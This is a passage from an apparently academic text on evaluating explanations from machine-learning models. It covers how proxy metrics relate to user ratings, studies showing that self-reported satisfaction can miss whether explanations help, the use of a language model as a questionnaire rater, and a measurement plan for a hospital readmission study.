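P = ½ + arcsin(r) / π.

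A metric can also be judged by how many people it would take for their average rating to predict the general opinion as well as the metric does. The last column of the table gives this number, based on the assumption that 20% of the variation in one person's ratings reflects differences between explanations that people in general would agree on, and that the rest is personal taste and noise.

| Correlation with average ratings | Better-rated explanation chosen | Equivalent number of raters |
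|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 60% | Less than 1 |
| 0.5 | 67% | About 1 |
| 0.7 | 75% | About 4 |
| 0.9 | 86% | About 17 |

The best metric in the study by Liedeker et al. had a correlation of 0.31 with user ratings across all the explanations. A metric with a correlation that low is only a little better than guessing at picking which of two explanations users would rate higher, and guessing would be right 50% of the time. To be right 95% of the time, a metric would need a correlation of about 0.99.

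These probabilities are for random pairs, and real choices can be easier or harder. With a correlation of 0.7, the metric is right about 92% of the time when two explanations' scores are two standard deviations apart, but only 64% when they are half a standard deviation apart. The metric could therefore be good enough to discard the worst candidates but too weak to choose between the two best.

The validation study also needs enough explanations, no matter how many people rate each one. If a study finds a correlation of 0.8 with 30 explanations, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.62 to 0.90. With 100 explanations, it narrows to about 0.72 to 0.86.

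Even a perfect correlation with questionnaire ratings only shows that a metric ranks explanations correctly. A hospital that wants to know whether its staff find the explanations acceptable needs to know whether the average rating is 2 or 4 out of 5. A metric can provide this only if researchers have also calibrated it to the rating scale.

### Trust, reliance and understanding

No score computed from the table of importance values can replace studying users when the property is an experience or an outcome. Reliance is one such property. Two teams might use a readmission model that is right for 80% of patients. The first team follows 90% of the model's correct predictions and 70% of its wrong ones, while the second follows 95% and 50%. Both teams follow the model for 86% of patients, but the first makes the wrong decision for 22% of patients and the second for only 14%. Both teams could have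 seen the same explanations, which would receive the same scores.

Researchers can study users without a questionnaire, and a questionnaire could mislead them. Two teams might report the same trust in a model even if only one is good at recognizing its mistakes. In an experiment where participants judged the fat content of meals themselves, Buçinca and colleagues found that people noticed the AI's errors better when the explanations showed similar meals than when they listed ingredients, even though people trusted and preferred the ingredient lists. A metric that perfectly predicted their preferences would have scored the ingredient lists higher, although they made errors harder to notice.

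Shymanski et al. tested whether people are satisfied with empty explanations. Their 189 participants chose the age at which people in invented scenarios should claim US Social Security, a public pension with monthly payments that rise if the person waits. After each of ten practice scenarios, one group received an informative explanation, for example that a person with a long lifespan should claim later to get higher monthly payments. A second group received a "placebic" explanation, which only repeated that the best age was the one with the highest benefits, and a third received none. All groups then took a test of ten scenarios without help.

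| Group | Average error in the test, in years |
|---|---|
| Informative explanations | 2.52 |
| No explanations | 2.87 |
| Placebic explanations | 3.05 |

Participants given informative explanations made significantly smaller errors than those given placebic ones. Compared with participants given no explanations, they made smaller errors, though not significantly so, and earned significantly larger bonuses for accurate answers. Satisfaction with the AI agent was equivalent in the two groups given explanations, to within half a point on a seven-point scale.

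That equivalence only just reached statistical significance, and two of the three statements about the agent were about whether participants had enjoyed it or the collaboration. More specific statements did slightly better. Ratings of how much the explanations had helped correlated with test errors at −0.32, so people who gave higher ratings tended to make smaller errors. But these ratings did not differ significantly between the informative and placebic explanations, and Shymanski et al. suggest that people rated the explanations higher because they had done well.

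Both experiments used tasks for the general public, and Shymanski et al. cite evidence that experts' ratings are more informative. Still, a failure of self-report is a reason to measure performance directly rather than to predict the ratings with a formula, since a formula that predicts satisfaction perfectly will also rate empty explanations as highly as informative ones.

The 2023 example kept the questionnaire for understanding, which Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues define as the user's ability to interpret the system's output correctly. Users can misjudge their own ability, so a test measures it better than a questionnaire. Their inventory lists only questionnaires for understanding, partly because it left out experimental tasks.

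The task used to test a metric should also resemble the work people will do with the explanations. In forward simulation, people have to pay attention to the explanation because their task is to predict the model's output. Buçinca and colleagues argue that people who are busy with their own decision may barely look at it. A metric that predicts success in forward simulation may therefore fail to predict whether an explanation improves decisions.

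### Language models as raters

A large language model can fill in the questionnaire in place of people. Unlike a formula applied to importance values, it can consider the wording of an explanation and, if it accepts images, the plot. Hu Fleischhauer, Zharova and colleagues (2026) tested this with GPT-5.4 in *XAI-ARENA*. In each prompt, they assigned the model one of four roles (machine learning developer, data scientist, manager or end user), described the prediction and the explanation, and asked it to rate the explanation from 1 to 7 on eight qualities, including clarity, actionability and faithfulness. They collected more than 17,000 sets of ratings for explanations from five methods.

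They compared some of these ratings with those of 48 people recruited online. The main comparison used four text explanations of a single case, in which a model predicted whether a telephone customer would leave. Two came from SHAP and two from DiCE, a method that generates counterfactuals. Each explanation was rated on eight qualities, giving 32 pairs of average ratings with a rank correlation of 0.69. A metric with this correlation would choose the better-rated of two explanations about 75% of the time.

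However, much of this correlation could come from differences between the questions. GPT-5.4's ratings of all the text explanations averaged 5.70 for clarity and 2.89 for actionability. If people also rate explanations higher for clarity than for actionability, the ratings will correlate even if GPT-5.4's scores don't separate good explanations from bad ones. Suppose people give explanation A 5.9 for clarity and 3.1 for actionability, and explanation B 5.7 and 2.9. If the language model gives A 5.7 and 2.9, and B 5.9 and 3.1, the rank correlation over the four pairs of ratings is 0.6, although the model scores the worse explanation higher on both questions.

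To be useful for choosing between explanations, a metric must agree with people within each question. The within-question correlations between GPT-5.4 and people ranged from 1.00 for perceived simplicity and transparency to −0.89 for actionability, where GPT-5.4 ranked the explanations in almost the opposite order to people. With only four explanations, a perfect match would happen by chance one time in 24, so neither the high correlations nor the low ones are reliable. Hu Fleischhauer and colleagues call the results for single questions exploratory.

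The prompt also names the explanation method and the type of model, which could influence the ratings. GPT-5.4 may have learned from its training data that SHAP has a good reputation and that logistic regression is easy to interpret. Its ratings are consistent with this: SHAP got the highest average for faithfulness, and logistic regression got the highest for transparency. The explanation method accounted for about 87% of the variation in faithfulness ratings. These patterns could also reflect real differences between the methods and models. Researchers could test this by removing the names from the prompt, or by labelling a LIME explanation as SHAP to see whether its rating rises.

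GPT-5.4's faithfulness ratings can't replace a fidelity metric, because it gets a description of the model but can't run the model on altered inputs. For SHAP and LIME explanations, its ratings correlated at only −0.13 with a metric that removes the most important features first. They correlated much more strongly with stability, at 0.66 to 0.75, but Hu Fleischhauer and colleagues note that this may be partly because SHAP scored higher on both measures.

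The four roles are untested too. The role in the prompt strongly affected ratings of simplicity and clarity, but the comparison with people averaged over all four roles, so it can't show whether GPT-5.4 in the role of an end user answers as real end users do, let alone as a cardiologist would. Hu Fleischhauer and colleagues recommend the ratings for large-scale screening and do not propose to replace human evaluation. Such screening is reasonable if a check with the intended users shows that the language model can at least recognize the worst explanations.

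For *ExCritique*, Hossain, Mudireddy and Hoque (2026) interviewed nine AI researchers and practitioners about evaluating generated explanations and similar text. Those in industry said they almost always used automated judges by default. A professor described a more careful routine, in which the team collects human ratings for a small subset and compares them with the automated scores across the larger dataset.

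The same data can make a questionnaire shorter without replacing it. If the rated subset is random, the researcher can average the automated scores over all the explanations and use the human ratings to correct that average for the scores' errors. When there are many more scores than ratings, n ratings give about the same precision as n / (1 − r²) ratings would without the scores, where r is the correlation between the score and a single person's rating. At r = 0.7, 100 ratings are as precise as 196 would be without the scores. An r of 0.3 is probably more realistic because single ratings are noisy, and 100 ratings are then only as precise as 110. A weak score therefore saves little time, but the correction keeps its errors from biasing the average.

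### The readmission study, property by property

Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues chose 17 properties for the study of the readmission model and its force plots. They left out fidelity and consistency, although they list higher correctness as a possible cause of higher trust. Without a measure of fidelity, the study could find that staff trust and understand the explanations even if those explanations misdescribe the model. The table adds both properties, with a suggested instrument for each.

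| Property | Instrument | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Model performance | Metric | Accuracy on this hospital's patients |
| Fidelity (added) | Metric | Whether the values predict changes in the output, with the baseline that SHAP used |
| Consistency (added) | Metric | Agreement between repeated runs, if SHAP uses sampling |
| Continuity | Metric | Change in the explanation compared with change in the model's output |
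| Certainty | No proven metric | Nothing yet |
| Representativeness | Metric | Share of patients to whom the explanation applies |
| Size | Metric | Number of features in the plot |
| Structure | Questionnaire or timed task | Whether staff find the main reasons quickly |
| Form of cognitive chunks | Questionnaire | Whether each feature means something to staff |
| Information expectedness | Questionnaire | Whether the reasons surprised them |
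| Cognitive load | Workload questionnaire | Effort during the task |
| Perceived model competence | Questionnaire | Whether staff think the model can do the job |
| Alignment with situational context | Questionnaire | Whether the plot suits the time and place of the decision |
| Curiosity | Questionnaire or eye tracking | Interest in the explanation |
| Controllability | Questionnaire | Whether staff feel they can question or correct the system |
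| Trust | Questionnaire | Confidence in the system |
| Understanding | Test | Predicting the model's output for altered patient records |
| Reliance | Observed behaviour | Share of correct and of wrong predictions that staff follow |
| Performance | Observed behaviour | Share of correct discharge decisions |

The metrics in the table measure facts about the model and the explanations, which staff could not have reported accurately. None of them replaces a question about perception. The form of cognitive chunks is still measured by questionnaire because covariate homogeneity is the same for every column of patient data.

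Information expectedness is the best candidate for a proxy metric. The hospital could ask several clinicians which features they expect to matter for each patient, score how closely the explanations match their lists, and check the scores against other clinicians' reports of surprise. Until it has done this, it should ask staff whether the explanations surprise them. Trust needs a questionnaire because it is a feeling, but the study should also report how often staff rely on the model when it is right and when it is wrong, to show whether they trust it when they should.

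Performance is hard to measure because if staff keep a patient in hospital, nobody learns whether she would have returned after a discharge. The researchers could instead use records of whether previously discharged patients returned. But those patients had seemed well enough to go home, so the results may not apply to sicker ones.

The planned structural equation model creates another problem for the metrics, because it uses scores averaged over the individual explanations. If all staff members review the same patients, they all have the same average score, which can't explain why some of them trust the system more than others do. The scores become useful only if different groups see explanations that differ in content. For future work, Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues suggest comparing two visualizations of the same SHAP values, but every abstraction-level score would be identical for both.

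If staff do not have time to answer all these questions, each person could answer a random subset. Structural equation models can handle answers that are missing by design, as long as enough people answer each pair of questions. The estimates would be less precise, but they would still come from the people who use the explanations.
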